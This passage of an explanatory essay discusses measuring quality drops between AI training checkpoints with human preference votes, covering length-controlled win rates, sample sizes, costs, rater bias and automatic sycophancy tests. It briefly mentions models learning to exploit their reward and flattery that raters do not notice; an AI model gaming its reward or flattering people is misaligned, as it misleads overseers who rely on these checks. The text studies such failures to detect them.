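One report of a failure doesn't show that the new checkpoint fails more often than the old one. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% takes roughly 2,300 outputs from each checkpoint. For a severe failure, investigating the first report is more sensible than waiting for a significant difference. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had sent one prompt a week, a failure rate of 0.5% would have meant 2.5 million failures a week.

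### What the remedies cost

**Length-controlled win rates.** Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the votes, using the identity of each model and the logarithm of the ratio between the summaries' lengths. For two checkpoints, this becomes

log-odds of winning = θ + γ log(length ratio)

Setting the log ratio to zero leaves θ, the estimated log-odds of winning when the outputs are equally long. Suppose the current checkpoint wins 51% of votes with outputs that are typically 30% longer, and that doubling the length raises the odds of winning by 50%. The adjusted win rate is about 47.2%, which shows part of the fall that the raw win rate hid.

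The adjustment needs no new kind of data, but it makes the estimate less precise. Near a 50% win rate, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of about

1 + (x̄/s)²

where x̄ is the average log length ratio and s is its standard deviation. If x̄ is half of s, a 618-vote check needs about 770 votes. If the two are equal, it needs about 1,240. If one checkpoint's outputs are always longer by the same proportion, the votes can't separate length from quality at all.

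*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to an AI judge's verdicts. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rankings from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the corrected verdicts agree more closely with human voters, but those voters may also favor longer answers.

The adjustment may also remove real quality. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of benchmark results fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of ten models, answer length still had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings after an adjustment for style, down from 0.78. It is therefore best to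 report both the raw and adjusted win rates, and to read the outputs when the two differ widely.

Giving voters more time and better tools raises the cost of each vote but can lower the total cost if it reduces the bias enough. At the earlier crowd-worker rate, a three-minute vote costs about $0.99 after discards, so 618 votes cost about $610 instead of $190. But cutting a 3-point bias to 1 point would reduce the votes needed to detect a 5-point fall from 3,864 to 966, and the total cost from about $1,200 to $950.

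Wen and colleagues didn't compare different time limits, so it's unclear how much time would reduce the bias. Tools that check facts or run thorough tests seem more promising than asking raters to reconsider. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the experimenter secretly swapped some of people's choices for the other option, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. The repeat questions described earlier can expose inconsistent raters, but they wouldn't detect a consistent preference for flattery.

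A small expert panel is better for finding problems that crowd workers miss than for measuring a win rate. For $1,000, a developer can buy about 3,200 crowd votes on short answers or 95 specialist votes at $10.50 each. With 95 votes, a check can reliably detect a drop in the win rate only if it falls to about 37% or lower. But if a fault appears in 5% of outputs and experts always recognize it, having them read 59 outputs gives a 95% chance of finding it.

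Experts can share biases too, as the lawyers' response to length suggests. Asking them to look for specific faults and explain what they find is more useful than collecting a few more overall preferences.

Separate tests with checkable answers cost little, because software can grade factual questions, programs and many sycophancy tests. For example, a developer can ask questions in which the user states a wrong answer, and count how often the model agrees. If these prompts trigger the failure 10% of the time, 29 of them give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same chance takes 598 ordinary prompts if they trigger it 1 time in 200.

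These tests can't replace the human check, because the two measure different things. In *RSI Arena*, scores on two mathematics competitions had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30 with human ratings. Tests also catch only the failures that someone thought to look for.

If the developer splits the 5% chance of a false stop equally between the human check and one automatic test, the human check needs about 785 votes instead of 618. A developer can avoid the extra votes by investigating a poor test result instead of stopping the run automatically.

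### Falls that people can see

Preference checks are still useful because many failures are obvious to raters. For example, raters noticed the decline in the heavily optimized summarization models described earlier. Wen and colleagues say that developers can usually tell from reading a few examples that a model has learned to exploit its reward.

The interpretation of a check depends on which checkpoint the raters' bias favors. If raters are biased toward the newer checkpoint and still prefer the older one, the true fall in quality is probably larger than the measured one, and the developer has good reason to stop. A win for the newer checkpoint is weaker evidence, because the bias could account for it. If training makes answers shorter or less flattering, raters may prefer the older checkpoint even though the newer one is better, so the developer should find out why they prefer it before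 abandoning the run.
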